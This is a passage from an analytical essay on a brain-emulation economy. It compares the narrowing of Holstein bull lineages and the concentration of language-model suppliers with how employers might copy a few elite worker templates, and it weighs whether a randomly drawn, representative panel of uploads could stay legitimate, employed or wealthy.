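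Each sperm carries a random half of a bull's genes, but the Y chromosome passes from father to son almost unchanged, so geneticists can use it to trace male lines. *A limited number of Y chromosome lineages* (2015) used pedigrees to trace the male lines of 62,897 Holstein bulls born in North America between 1950 and 2013. In the 2010s, 51.06% of bulls belonged to the male line of Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation and 48.78% to that of Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, two bulls from the 1960s. The remaining 0.16% belonged to a third line.

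These percentages make the breed look less varied than it is. Male lines can die out by chance, as surnames do, and a bull with only daughters leaves no male line even if his genes are widespread. Chief's line includes almost half of all bulls, but according to *Distribution of Recessive Genetic Defect Carriers in Holstein Friesian Cattle*, he supplied only 14% of the breed's genes.

Effective population size is a better measure of overall genetic variety. It is the size of an idealized population that would lose variety at the same rate. Doekes, Veerkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Trends in genome-wide and region-specific genetic diversity*, studied the DNA of 6,280 bulls from the Dutch-Flemish breeding program, born between 1986 and 2015. They estimated an effective population of 69 to 102, although the breed has millions of cows.

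Chief's and Elevation's lines took about 50 years to become dominant, or ten generations at the five years per generation that Doekes and colleagues measured. Some breeds have largely displaced others at a similar pace. Estonian Reds and Estonian Holsteins were equally common in the mid-1980s. *Genetic Variation and Composition of Two Commercial Estonian Dairy Cattle Breeds* reports that by 2023, Holsteins, which give more milk, made up 89% of the country's dairy cows.

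Faster reproduction seems to speed up this concentration. *Ecuadorian Holstein-Friesian cattle paternal lineages* found that male lines disappeared more rapidly as artificial insemination and embryo transfer spread. An employer could switch to another emulated worker the next morning, whereas a farmer has to wait years for a calf to give milk.

### What a popular bull cost

Chief had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and two million great-granddaughters. He carried one broken copy of APAF1, a gene that embryos need to develop normally. A calf with one broken copy is healthy, but one with two dies before birth. The defect therefore did no visible harm until Chief's descendants began to mate with one another.

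Geneticists looked for stretches of DNA that some Holsteins should have inherited from both parents but none had. Among tens of thousands of animals, none had two copies of a certain stretch of Chief's DNA. Sequencing Chief and three of his sons led to the mutation. Later tests of 246,773 Holsteins found 5,299 carriers and no animal with two broken copies. With that many carriers, random mating would have produced about 28 such animals.

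The mutation ended an estimated 525,000 pregnancies worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of about $420 million. The extra milk that farmers got by using Chief was worth an estimated $25 billion to $30 billion, roughly 60 to 70 times that cost.

The higher estimate compares Chief with an average bull of 1962. Without him, breeders would have used the next-best bull and lost much less than $30 billion. An employer would similarly lose little by giving some of the work to the second-best clan to protect against a hidden flaw in the best one.

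A flaw in a template could stay hidden in much the same way. One of Ana's blind spots might do no harm until copies of her were also checking her contracts.

Discovering a flaw can also reduce a market's variety. The third male line, Penstate Ivanhoe Star's, declined largely because he and his son Bell carried two lethal genetic conditions, according to Hoard's Dairyman's *Three “young” bulls*. Breeding companies dropped the carriers and then many of the line's other males. Chief's line also had a defect but survived. The share of Holsteins carrying that defect fell from over 8% in the 1980s and 1990s to 2% in 2015, as breeders selected for fertility and later against the mutation.

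Geneticists are still finding such defects. *Bovine Lymphocyte Intestinal Retention Defect (BLIRD)* (Dutheil, Gausseres and colleagues, 2025) describes an immune disorder that affects about 2.3 in every 1,000 French Holsteins. Fewer than 64% of affected animals live past three years, compared with 87% of unaffected ones.

### Breeding rules and frozen semen

Around 2000, the Dutch-Flemish program introduced optimal contribution selection, which determines how much to use each bull so that the next generation improves as much as possible without inbreeding rising faster than a set limit. Doekes and colleagues found that inbreeding and kinship then dropped for a time. At about the same time, the program added health and fertility to its breeding goals, alongside milk and body shape, so the new selection method may not explain all of the drop.

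The improvement did not last. From about 2010, breeders could use a young bull's DNA to predict how good his daughters would be, instead of waiting years to milk them. Inbreeding then rose by 1.8% to 2.8% per generation, depending on the measure. Doekes and colleagues convert such rates with this formula:

**effective population size = 1 ÷ (2 × increase in inbreeding per generation)**

The new rates correspond to an effective population of only 18 to 28. Better prediction helped breeders agree sooner on the same few families. Investors who learned to predict talent before scanning might also settle on the same few people, and the panel would then lose the protection it gets from the investors' mistakes.

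*The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* reports that genomic selection led French breeders to spread offspring somewhat more evenly across bulls, though the change was smaller in Holsteins than in two other breeds. An even spread does not guarantee genetic variety, because the bulls may be close relatives.

Gene banks have done better at preserving lineages than at getting farmers to use them. In *Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages*, Dechow, Liu and colleagues (2020) fertilized eggs from elite modern cows with stored semen from two male lines that had since disappeared. This produced seven bulls and eight heifers. After a single generation, genetic tests put the bulls at about the breed average for total economic merit, with high scores for fertility and low scores for udders and build.

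Semen from these bulls is for sale, but few farmers are likely to come across it. The Bullvine (2026), a dairy trade publication, reported that the bulls were not in standard catalogs and that it could find no formal program for restoring male lines at three leading US industry organizations. Farmers who buy from the highest-ranked bulls also have no reason to choose an average one.

Old semen becomes more valuable when breeders change their goals. The Dutch gene bank holds semen from 5,457 Holstein bulls. It would add little to breeders' current overall index, but could help them considerably if they put more weight on fertility. A stored panel of templates might be useful for the same reason if employers later wanted a trait that nobody had looked for when choosing the elite templates.

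But the lost bull lines caught up by mating with elite cows, and emulations cannot mate. A stored copy of Budi would still have the same disadvantage in audits.

Inbreeding also gives dairy farmers a reason to want unrelated bulls, although experts still disagree about how much harm it does. According to *Inbreeding*, an episode of the University of Minnesota podcast The Moos Room, inbreeding in US Holsteins has risen from 3.7% in the mid-1990s to nearly 11%, which hurts survival, fertility and profits. Employers of emulations would not have this problem, so they would have less reason than farmers to look outside the leading lines, unless errors shared among copies proved expensive enough.

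### Copied workers that already exist

Language models are the closest thing to emulated workers available today. A company trains a model once and can then run as many identical copies as it has hardware for. Some customers choose a model directly, while others use an app whose developer has chosen the model for them.

A few suppliers have most of the market, but their lead has shrunk. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of all suppliers' squared percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

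| | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 4,558 | 2,086 |
| Equivalent number of equal suppliers | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Share of the four largest | about 95% | 81% |
| OpenAI's share | 65% | 34% |

Business spending looks more concentrated. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites an industry survey of 495 US enterprises in which three providers received 88% of spending on language model access and one had 54% of the market for coding.

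The best public data on individual models come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch among hundreds of them. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed 249 models there for three months. The average model received about 734 million input tokens (short pieces of text) a day, but the median model received only 27 million. Most models had very little work, and the same might be true of most members of a panel.

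Different models lead in different kinds of work, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that none dominates across all uses. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) found from OpenRouter's 2025 data that a few commercial suppliers dominate some kinds of work, including translation, programming and legal tasks. This supports Hanson's expectation that a few clans would lead each occupation, which until now rested mainly on market shares of consumer brands.

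OpenRouter may not be typical, however. Nagle and Yue estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that it handles just under 1% of the market. Fradkin warns that its data overrepresent programming and role-playing apps and exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. Customers who sign up for a service that makes switching easy probably also switch more than others.

### How quickly leaders lose their place

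New models on OpenRouter gain most of their initial users within weeks. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, but Fradkin saw no obvious drop in the use of competing models. Two Google models released around the same time also grew quickly without visibly reducing the use of others. Elite templates could gain share from the panel in the same way.

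Customers change suppliers more slowly. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, a change of about 1.28 in the log odds, the measure used earlier for the spread of elite templates. That is about 0.036 a month, roughly half the pace in the slowest of the earlier cases, in which jobs for the panel grow 10% more slowly than jobs for the elite. At 0.036 a month, elite templates that started with one job in 1,000 would need about 16 years to reach half of all jobs.

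If emulated employers also moved this slowly, the panel would keep most jobs for the whole year or two that Hanson's era lasts. But the people who buy AI models think and negotiate at human speed, while an emulated manager running a thousand times faster could hold three years of meetings in about a day.

Buyers do not always choose the cheapest model. In Fradkin's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more than twice as much per token and scored lower on a coding benchmark. The first version of the Google model was free but had usage limits for developers. Closed models also still sell, although Demirer and colleagues report that models of comparable intelligence with publicly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cost about 90% less.

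If customers will pay ten times as much for a model they trust, an employer might pay Ana twice as much as a stranger, so the simple rule that whoever produces the most per dollar gets all the work may not hold.

The comparison is less encouraging for her than it looks. Benchmarks may miss differences in quality that customers can see. Customers may also not care about a model's price when it is small relative to the value of the work. In Hanson's scenario, however, labor is a large part of costs, and an employer with a million workers would notice if each cost twice as much as necessary.

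Estimates of how buyers respond to price vary. *State of AI* (2026) compared models on OpenRouter and found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, but more expensive models are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 82.4% of the 170 active users surveyed, a fairly tech-savvy group, had used at least two chat assistants in the past six months. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms now try several models, but most concentrate their use on one. Employers might do the same with templates, giving many panel members a trial and then copying one.

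AI companies can overtake a leader by building a better model, so the leading models change often. Clans would have much less opportunity to overtake a leader, because in Hanson's scenario nobody knows how to redesign a brain beyond small tweaks. Once investors had searched the ten billion people alive for the best templates, they might have to wait for a gifted child to grow up to find a better one, and the era would probably be over by then. The leading clans could therefore stay dominant for longer than AI models do.

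### If AI does the work instead

AI could also prevent the competition among templates from starting. Hanson assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived, which would leave a long period of high demand for emulated workers. But AI models already do paid work, while emulation researchers are still working on the fruit fly.

In the earlier example, a copy of Ana did six audits an hour on hardware that cost $12 an hour, so she needed $2 per audit. Suppose an AI model can do the same audit for 20 cents. Ana would then earn $1.20 an hour. The world's best worker is estimated to be 2.1 times as productive as the panel's best, but someone with that advantage over Ana would still earn only about $2.50. No employer would hire either of them, because neither would cover the cost of the hardware, so it would no longer matter which was better.

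Demirer and colleagues report in a 2026 version of their study that the price of a given level of machine intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Cheaper computers would also reduce the cost of running an emulation. But AI developers can also save money by redesigning their models, while an emulation has to reproduce everything the brain does, including what is no use for auditing.

If AI did every job more cheaply, a panel chosen to represent humanity would face no pressure from employers to change its make-up. Its members would also earn no wages, so they would have to live on savings or public support.

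If AI did most jobs but not all, the pressure would continue in the remaining work, which might be jobs such as counseling, where clients insist on dealing with a human mind. Employers would then look for people whom clients trust and like, and would still have no reason to hire a cross-section of humanity. There would also be room for fewer clans, because fewer distinct tasks would be left.

### Who pays for a representative sample

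Opinion researchers do want a cross-section of the population, and some now try to simulate one. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), by Park and colleagues, used interviews with 1,052 Americans to build AI agents that each imitate one participant. The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the agents matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

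The agents' 85% score is relative to how often people repeated their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would have matched 68%. The agents are also not emulations, because they imitate what a person says without reproducing the person's brain.

Researchers have since used simulated people to study reactions to vaccine campaigns, universal basic income and, in *Conditional Endorsement*, Canada's national AI strategy. They do this to get a guess at how the public will respond before anyone pays for a real survey or tries the policy. Some of these simulated populations are now very large, such as the 500 million personas offered by *S²-MAS* (2026).

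But a client who wants representative answers may not need representative workers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a specialized system, small enough to run on a laptop, that simulates Europeans without interviewing anyone. On standard opinion surveys, it did about as well as two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On new questions, the general-purpose models did better. Matching the real distribution would have required moving 3.7% and 3.3% of their answers, compared with 4.7% of the specialized system's. A single versatile worker who is good at predicting other people could similarly take over much of the panel's polling work.

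Even if clients insisted on the real panel, a pollster would want only one copy of each member, because a second copy of Budi would mostly repeat what the first one said. Polling would be unusual among jobs in giving all 1,000 clans equal shares, though those shares would be tiny.

If a survey takes each of the panel's 1,000 members an hour, it requires 1,000 hours of work, or half a year for one full-time worker. A million surveys a year would therefore support 500,000 full-time jobs. Even if the panel held all of those jobs, it would make up only 0.05% of the workforce in an economy with a billion emulated workers.

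Long careers would also make panel members less useful for polling. Within a calendar month, a fast-running member would have a lifetime of experiences that no biological human shared. Pollsters who wanted to know what humans think would prefer to restart the original scans for each survey and would eventually need to scan new people.

### Where variety survived

By the measure used for AI suppliers, the Holstein male lines are as concentrated as a market with two equal firms, compared with almost five for AI. This is probably in part because dairy breeders rank bulls on much the same index, while buyers of AI want help with many kinds of work. That suggests the number of clans would depend more on how much jobs differ than on how many people were scanned. Neither market is evidence for a particular total, such as a few hundred.

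Storage was the cheapest way to preserve variety. Frozen semen kept two bull lines available for decades after farmers stopped using them, and an archive of scans could do the same for a panel, without the gradual dilution from breeding. But an archive does not create jobs for the people scanned. Similarly, semen from the restored bulls can be for sale without appearing in ordinary catalogs.

The Dutch-Flemish rule affected which bulls breeders used, but variety fell again once breeders had a better way to find the best ones. Quotas or subsidies for panel members could have the same problem, because every improvement in finding talent would make it more expensive for employers to keep hiring panel members.

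## What makes a choice of templates legitimate, and how hiring can undo it

If keeping panel members in work is expensive, a government needs a reason to pay for it. The usual reason would be that the panel is legitimate, meaning people have grounds to accept the choice as rightful, and that the workforce employers would choose instead is not. Supporters could argue that the draw was fair, that the people affected consented, that the panel resembles humanity, or that it does more good than the alternatives. A fair draw remains fair whatever employers do afterward, but their hiring can soon leave the panel with almost none of the world's work.

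### Four grounds for a panel's claim

A fair procedure gives everyone the same chance and lets nobody pick favorites. If a simple lottery chose 1,000 people from six billion adults, a rice farmer and a head of state would each have one chance in six million.

A lottery is harder to justify by consent than an election, because no one authorizes the winner of a draw the way voters authorize the people they elect. The political theorist Bernard Manin argues in *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997) that this helps explain why modern states elect their representatives, although Athens filled most of its offices by lot. A referendum approving the lottery in advance would supply some of the missing consent. The people on a panel of templates would also have to consent to being scanned.

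Resembling a group is different from acting for it, a distinction Hanna Pitkin drew in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Budi resembles other Javanese rice farmers, but they gave him no instructions and can't dismiss him. His place on the panel means that someone with their background is present, but it doesn't mean that he will look after their interests.

Good results are the least reliable reason to use a lottery, because someone who cares only about results should drop it as soon as another method looks better.

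Citizens' assemblies bring randomly chosen residents together to advise on policy. Their organizers already have to trade off giving every volunteer an equal chance of a seat against making the panel resemble the population. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan et al., 2021) describes the problem. Typically only 2% to 5% of those invited agree to take part, and some groups agree more often than others. Suppose 200 graduates and 100 other people volunteer for a panel of 30, in a place where a third of adults are graduates. A panel that mirrors the population needs 10 graduates and 20 others, so each graduate has a 5% chance of a seat and everyone else has a 20% chance.

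Their algorithm searches among the panels that meet the quotas and sets the odds of drawing each one. It makes the least likely volunteer's chance of being chosen as high as possible, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. This gets as close to equal chances as the quotas allow.

### Proposals for whom to scan first

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a representative panel of templates. Most existing proposals are to choose people for their character or skills.

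In *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy compare choosing the first upload to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. They would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65, but exclude people with brain injuries, certain mental disorders or convictions for violence, as well as the research staff and their relatives. Applicants who did well on tests of personality and values would then live with the researchers for a while before the final choice.

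Feygin and colleagues hope to upload several people from different ethnic and cultural backgrounds. But they also want people who avoid conflict and who care more about everyone's welfare than about tradition or power. The resulting group might look representative of humanity but leave out most of its disagreements. They advise against a popular election and would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers together if possible.

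*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, also considers uploading people chosen for a purpose. They are researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and the aim is to let them think faster.

A similar suggestion appears in the LessWrong comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, where the post's author said organizers could choose the first few batches of uploads for philosophical competence. A reader replied that many people would oppose this because the candidates' views would not be representative. Atheists, for example, would be heavily overrepresented. The reader also asked why the first uploads would go on to upload everyone else once they had power. The author answered that they themselves, if uploaded, would probably try to include a lot of rationalists (members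 of the forum's own community) in the second batch.

Another approach would be to combine many people into one emulation. In a thought experiment from *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025), a company averages the brain scans of thousands of high-functioning volunteers to make an emulation called Emma. At first she barely has beliefs or desires, and she needs the equivalent of millions of years of processing and adjustment before she thinks coherently. Bradley and Saad use Emma to illustrate how developers might mistreat such a mind, not to recommend averaging. An emulation made this way would have little claim to represent the volunteers, because the company's adjustments might shape it more than any one of them did.

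Even specialists give the question little attention. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists failed uploads, loss of privacy and mistreatment among the ethical problems, but not the choice of whom to scan.

### Volunteers who accept the loss of their brains

The scanning method would make the panel unrepresentative even before any employer gets involved. Early scans will probably destroy the brain, and Dalrymple's plan involves slicing it before imaging it. Hanson expected in 1994 that some people would accept this. *3. Uploading*, another LessWrong post, argues that people who expected to become slaves or second-class citizens would presumably refuse, unless uploading was their only way to avoid death. So if the organizers reserved places for people in their twenties, many of those places might go to people who were dying.

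Suppose that in each million adults, 300,000 believe that an emulation of them would really be them, and 700,000 do not. One in 100 of the believers volunteers for a destructive scan, as does one in 10,000 of the others. That makes 3,000 believers and 70 others, so about 98% of the volunteers are believers. If these proportions hold in every region and age group, a panel drawn from the volunteers and stratified by region and age will also be about 98% believers, compared with 30% of the population.

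The organizers could also stratify by belief and reserve 700 of the 1,000 places for people who think an emulation would not be them. Among six billion adults, there would be about 420,000 such volunteers. But these volunteers would be willing to go through what they regard as death. They might be desperate or devoted to a cause, and either way they would be a poor sample of the people who share their belief.

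No quota can correct for the panel members' willingness to be scanned. In this example, only 0.3% of adults would accept the scan, but everyone on the panel would. The organizers could include the other 99.7% only by scanning people who had refused, which would kill them.

Flanigan and colleagues proposed a more direct correction in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). They estimate how likely each volunteer was to come forward, and give volunteers from reluctant groups a higher chance of selection. In effect, a volunteer stands in for similar people who stayed home. This is reasonable when people turn down an assembly because they are busy. It works much less well when they refuse because of the very belief the panel is supposed to represent, and it can't work at all for people who would never volunteer.

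The volunteers would also resemble the workers employers want. Someone who agrees to let a scan destroy their brain because a copy will carry on may also accept short-lived copies. The earlier example assumed that 5% of the panel would accept unlimited copying. Among these volunteers the figure could be much higher, and hiring would then remove less variety because the panel would already have been narrowed to people willing to be scanned.

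The cost of scanning raises a separate problem of fairness. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* estimates that imaging one brain in ten years could take 600,000 microscopes, costing $120 billion in total. If X-ray imaging captured enough detail, the equipment might cost only $3 billion. Even at that price, imaging 1,000 brains in the same ten years would require $3 trillion of equipment. The organizers would probably scan a few members long before the rest, giving those few a head start in experience and reputation. A fair draw would therefore need a second lottery to decide the order of scanning.

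Feygin and colleagues want a long preparation period, so that candidates have time to withdraw, followed by lifelong support for the donor. After a destructive scan, no biological donor is left to receive support or change their mind. The emulation could ask to be switched off, but that would not restore the donor.

They also ask whether an emulation would be bound by a contract that only the original person signed. The problem is worse for cryonics patients, because nobody could ask them again if the terms changed. Hanson advised them to consider leaving explicit permission for uploading.

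### How hiring replaces a lawful panel

Suppose the organizers solve these problems as well as anyone can, and a treaty establishes the panel. The treaty sets rules for the draw and for consent to the scan, but none for copying or later scans. The following could then happen legally.

| Event | Who decides | Who agrees |
|---|---|---|
| An international body scans the panel | The governments that signed the treaty | The 1,000 members |
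| A law firm orders 200 copies of Ana | The firm | Ana |
| A pension fund pays for a million more | The fund's trustees | Ana's clan |
| A hosting company slows Budi down, then puts him in storage | The company, because he can't pay | Budi, when he signed the hosting contract |
| Investors scan a better tax lawyer from outside the panel | The investors and a licensing office | The new lawyer |

The law firm wanted contracts drafted, and the trustees had a duty to earn a return for their savers. The licensing office checked that the new lawyer was a genuine volunteer. Each had the authority to make its own decision, but nobody listed in the table had the authority to replace the panel or was asked to decide whether to replace it.

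The hosting company can cut Budi's costs by slowing him down instead of deleting him. If it costs $12 an hour to run him at human speed, running him at a thousandth of that speed costs about 1.2 cents an hour, or $105 a year. He would then experience less than nine hours in a calendar year. If asked on Monday morning whether he objected to the new workforce, he would have had about ten minutes to think by the following Monday. Anders Sandberg, who studies emulation, has asked in Gizmodo when it would be right to switch an emulation off and whether we should instead store it indefinitely. The article also raises the question of whether emulations have a right to run in real time.

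People who objected might also end up with fewer copies to voice their objections. A commenter on *3. Uploading* thought someone could probably power down troublemakers or copy them less often.

Budi might reasonably feel deceived. Suppose he gave up his brain because the organizers told him he would help represent humanity in the new economy. The organizers kept the promise to scan him, and no employer promised him a job. But he would not have volunteered to spend the era in storage, and he can't go back to his farm.

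If the panel was meant to make the minds doing the world's work resemble humanity, hiring has defeated that purpose. Some of the panel's claims to legitimacy remain, since the draw was fair, each member consented to the scan, and the panel in storage resembles humanity as well as it did on the first day.

One could argue that the governments authorized the outcome by leaving copying unregulated, especially if they had debated Hanson's forecast. A parliament could also vote openly to let employers decide who gets copied, which would give the replacement some democratic authority. Failing to regulate is weaker evidence of a decision than a vote, especially when the change could happen faster than a legislature usually acts. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that if we wait until the technology exists, it could be too late to decide what to do with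 it.

The bioethicist James Hughes made a related complaint in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). He called a very rapid transition dangerous and anti-democratic, and wanted strong regulation to slow it down. Hanson replied that his 1994 paper was mainly a forecast, and that the only way to avoid selection among uploads would be to severely limit both the number of uploads and the number of copies each person has.

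### The case that the market's choice is legitimate

The philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument for accepting such an outcome. He imagines that everyone starts with whatever share of wealth the reader considers just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust if they were entitled to their money and chose to give it to him. A government that wanted to preserve the original pattern would have to keep interfering with people's free choices.

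The argument fits the panel closely. Members start with equal shares, clients prefer Ana's contracts, and Ana agrees to make more copies of herself. A rule that kept all the shares equal would have to stop willing clients from hiring a willing lawyer.

Buyers' choices are also a kind of consent, and in some ways a better kind than a lottery's. In a lottery, only the people selected are asked to consent, and only once. Clients choose again every time they need a contract, and they can leave Ana as soon as she disappoints them.

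The economy would also produce more. With Hanson's figures, an average panel member does about 22% as much work as the world's best person on the same hardware. Giving members jobs that suit them would narrow the gap, but under a rule of equal shares the world's computers could still produce less than half of what they otherwise might.

Each of Ana's copies remembers agreeing to the copying beforehand, which puts them in a better position than the people David Hume described in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Hume argued that people do not consent to a government just by staying in their country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Hanson compares clans that choose many poorer copies over one richer one to parents who choose the expense of children.

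If most copies are glad to exist, they have good reason to resent being called illegitimate. A strict limit on copying would have kept nearly all of them from existing. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson said that the uploads whom regulators prevented from existing would be the poorest of all in dollar terms. He asked Hughes to specify whom he would take from and whom he would give to.

Biological humans might do well too. On Econlib, Caplan rejected Hanson's description of robots dominating the world, arguing that a firm's workers don't dominate its shareholders.

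### Consent to each step and consent to the outcome

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Nozick in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977) that people who buy tickets want to see a basketball game and may not think about the power that Chamberlain's fortune will give him. People who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born, will also have to live with that power.

People can consent to each step without consenting to the outcome, even when everyone understands the consequences. Suppose a million clients each save $10 by hiring Ana, and each would pay $50 for a representative workforce. One client's choice changes the workforce by only a millionth, so the loss to that client is worth a tiny fraction of a cent. Every client therefore hires Ana, and each ends up $10 richer but without something they valued at $50.

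If they valued a representative workforce at only $5 each, they would be better off having hired her. But they would make the same purchases in both cases, so their purchases can't show whether they accept the result. They would have to vote on it or express their view in some other way.

Budi is affected without being asked. Once Ana's copies push down the price of an audit, he can't pay for the computer he thinks with, even though nobody has taken his savings or broken a contract with him. Nozick would say that Budi was never entitled to a particular price for his work. That may be right as a point about property, but it doesn't mean that Budi agreed.

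Biological people who were never scanned are in a similar position. Hanson told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that all humans would quickly have to retire but would be rich collectively. The Future of Life Institute describes humans who resist the switch to emulations, or who are too old to be useful as emulations, as ending up on the sidelines. Even if humans are rich collectively, a person with no shares in anything could be destitute, and Caplan's comparison with shareholders does not cover that person.

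The copies' gratitude is a harder objection, but people can have full rights even if the process that produced them was illegitimate. The grandchildren of settlers on conquered land may love their lives and have every right to stay, but that does not make the conquest lawful. Similarly, a million copies of Ana could deserve protection even though nobody authorized them to replace the panel.

Their approval is also weak evidence, because the market would select for it. In the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 panel members refused to be copied, yet a survey of the workforce a year later would find that 99.98% accepted copying. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a coercive power does not count in its favor if that power produced the acceptance. Hiring need not be coercive, but the survey has a similar flaw because it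 mostly counts copies of people who agreed to be copied.

So Nozick's argument is a good reason not to punish Ana or her clients, who did nothing wrong, but a much weaker reason to treat the new workforce as humanity's choice.

### Whether a panel needs redrawing

One lottery is enough if its only purpose was to share out the first scans fairly, but not if the panel is supposed to go on resembling humanity. Citizens' assemblies usually disband after finishing their work, and permanent bodies chosen by lot change their members. Athens replaced its Council of 500 every year. Members of the permanent Citizens' Council in the German-speaking region of Belgium serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months.

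Renewal gives more people a turn and keeps members from becoming professional politicians. The second reason is much more pressing for emulations. At a thousand times human speed, a panel member would live through 18 months in about 13 hours. A member who kept running for a calendar year would age a thousand years, while humanity would have changed very little.

One solution would be to restart the original scans at regular intervals, which would destroy no more brains and would keep the panel resembling the volunteers as they were on the day of the scan. But each restarted Budi would know nothing about the emulation economy, and the older Budi would have to give up his place to the new one. A draw of new volunteers could include people who had come of age since the first draw, and it could correct much of the original bias if scanning no longer destroyed the brain. Until then, each new panel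 would require destroying the brains of another 1,000 people.

The organizers would also have to decide whether the population that the panel should resemble includes emulations. If there were a billion emulations and six billion biological adults, a lottery among all of them would give emulations about 143 of the 1,000 places. If the number of emulations then doubled every month, they would get about 571 places after three months and all but one or two after a year. Nearly all of those places would go to the clans that employers had copied most. If the organizers left emulations out, the panel could still resemble biological humanity, but almost every mind in the world would by then be ineligible.

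## Whether wealth and votes can stay representative when jobs do not

The panel could lose every job and still own the economy. Suppose its 1,000 members hold equal shares in all the computers that emulations run on, and in the power plants and cooling systems. They rent these to the best workers in the world, live on the proceeds and elect the government. Budi no longer needs his job auditing invoices, but he still owns a thousandth of the capital and has one of the 1,000 votes.

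Low wages make it more plausible that wealth could stay representative when jobs do not. Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income than they do now, but an emulation on a subsistence wage passes almost all of its pay to whoever supplies its hardware. If hardware costs $12 an hour and the best clan is 3.5% more productive than the second best, each of its copies earns about $12.42 an hour, of which $12 goes to the hardware supplier and 42 cents to the clan.

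### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to think a group can keep its share of influence. He asked whether people could compete with AI systems that have different goals, and he built on an earlier argument by Jessica Taylor.

Suppose the panel owns 99% of all capital and a rival clan owns 1%. The panel splits its holdings into 99 equal parts, each with a manager who copies the rival. If the rival buys chip factories, every manager does too. All 100 parts start equal and follow the same strategy, so on average they should end up equal, which leaves the panel with 99%.

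Budi lost his job to free copying, but free copying helps him as an owner. If the rival earns high returns by employing the world's best tax lawyer, the panel can employ copies of her for the same wage, even if its members have no talent of their own.

An index fund, which buys the same small fraction of every company, is the simplest way to follow everyone's strategy at once. Hanson expects strong financial competition to keep asset prices close to what theory predicts, so such a fund would rarely overpay. He also expects more private firms, and clans that act as units of finance, but an index fund can't buy into a business whose owners won't sell.

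Christiano listed many ways for his argument to fail, and several apply to the panel. People may be unable to get trustworthy help from the most capable minds, so their rivals plan better than they do. Rivals may also threaten people who are easier to hurt than they are. A clan with a million copies could lose a thousand of them with little harm, while Budi has only himself and whatever backups he can afford. A rival might also persuade people to want something else, so that they give up their influence voluntarily.

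The panel also can't earn the 42 cents, because that comes from being the best worker. Suppose that each month, for every $100 of property in the economy, rent buys another $100 of property and the elite clans save their whole margin, which buys $3.50 more. If the panel starts with all the property and spends nothing, its share falls to 98.3% after one month, 81% after a year and 66% after two years.

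The panel could try to buy the clans' margin. In 1994 Hanson suggested letting people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. But once everyone knows who the best workers are, their clans will ask a fair price. In this example, two years of their margin is worth about a third of all the property, so the panel would give up at the start what it would otherwise lose gradually. It would do much better to buy small fractions of many people's future wages before anyone knew whom employers would copy.

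### Who ends up with the wealth

Economists have studied the long-run version of this question as market selection. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in complete markets, only patience and accurate beliefs determine who keeps any wealth in the long run. Markets are complete if people can insure against, or bet on, any future event. Future wages then have a market price and count as part of a person's wealth from the start. Doing the work gives the elite clans a larger starting share of wealth, but no further advantage.

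A survey of this research, Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), combines patience and beliefs in one number:

**survival index = ln(discount factor) − belief error**

The discount factor measures patience. Someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 gives consumption next month 1% less weight than consumption now. The belief error (technically, relative entropy or Kullback-Leibler distance) measures how far a person's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero if they match. Anyone whose index is below the highest one eventually consumes almost nothing. In this model, attitudes to risk don't affect this result.

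Suppose the panel and its rivals earn the same return, but the panel spends 1% of its wealth each month and its rivals spend nothing. The panel's wealth relative to theirs then falls by 1% each month, however fast the economy grows.

| | Panel's wealth relative to a rival that started equal | Panel's share if it started with 50% of all capital | Panel's share if it started with 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
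| After 2 years | 79% | 44% | 98.7% |
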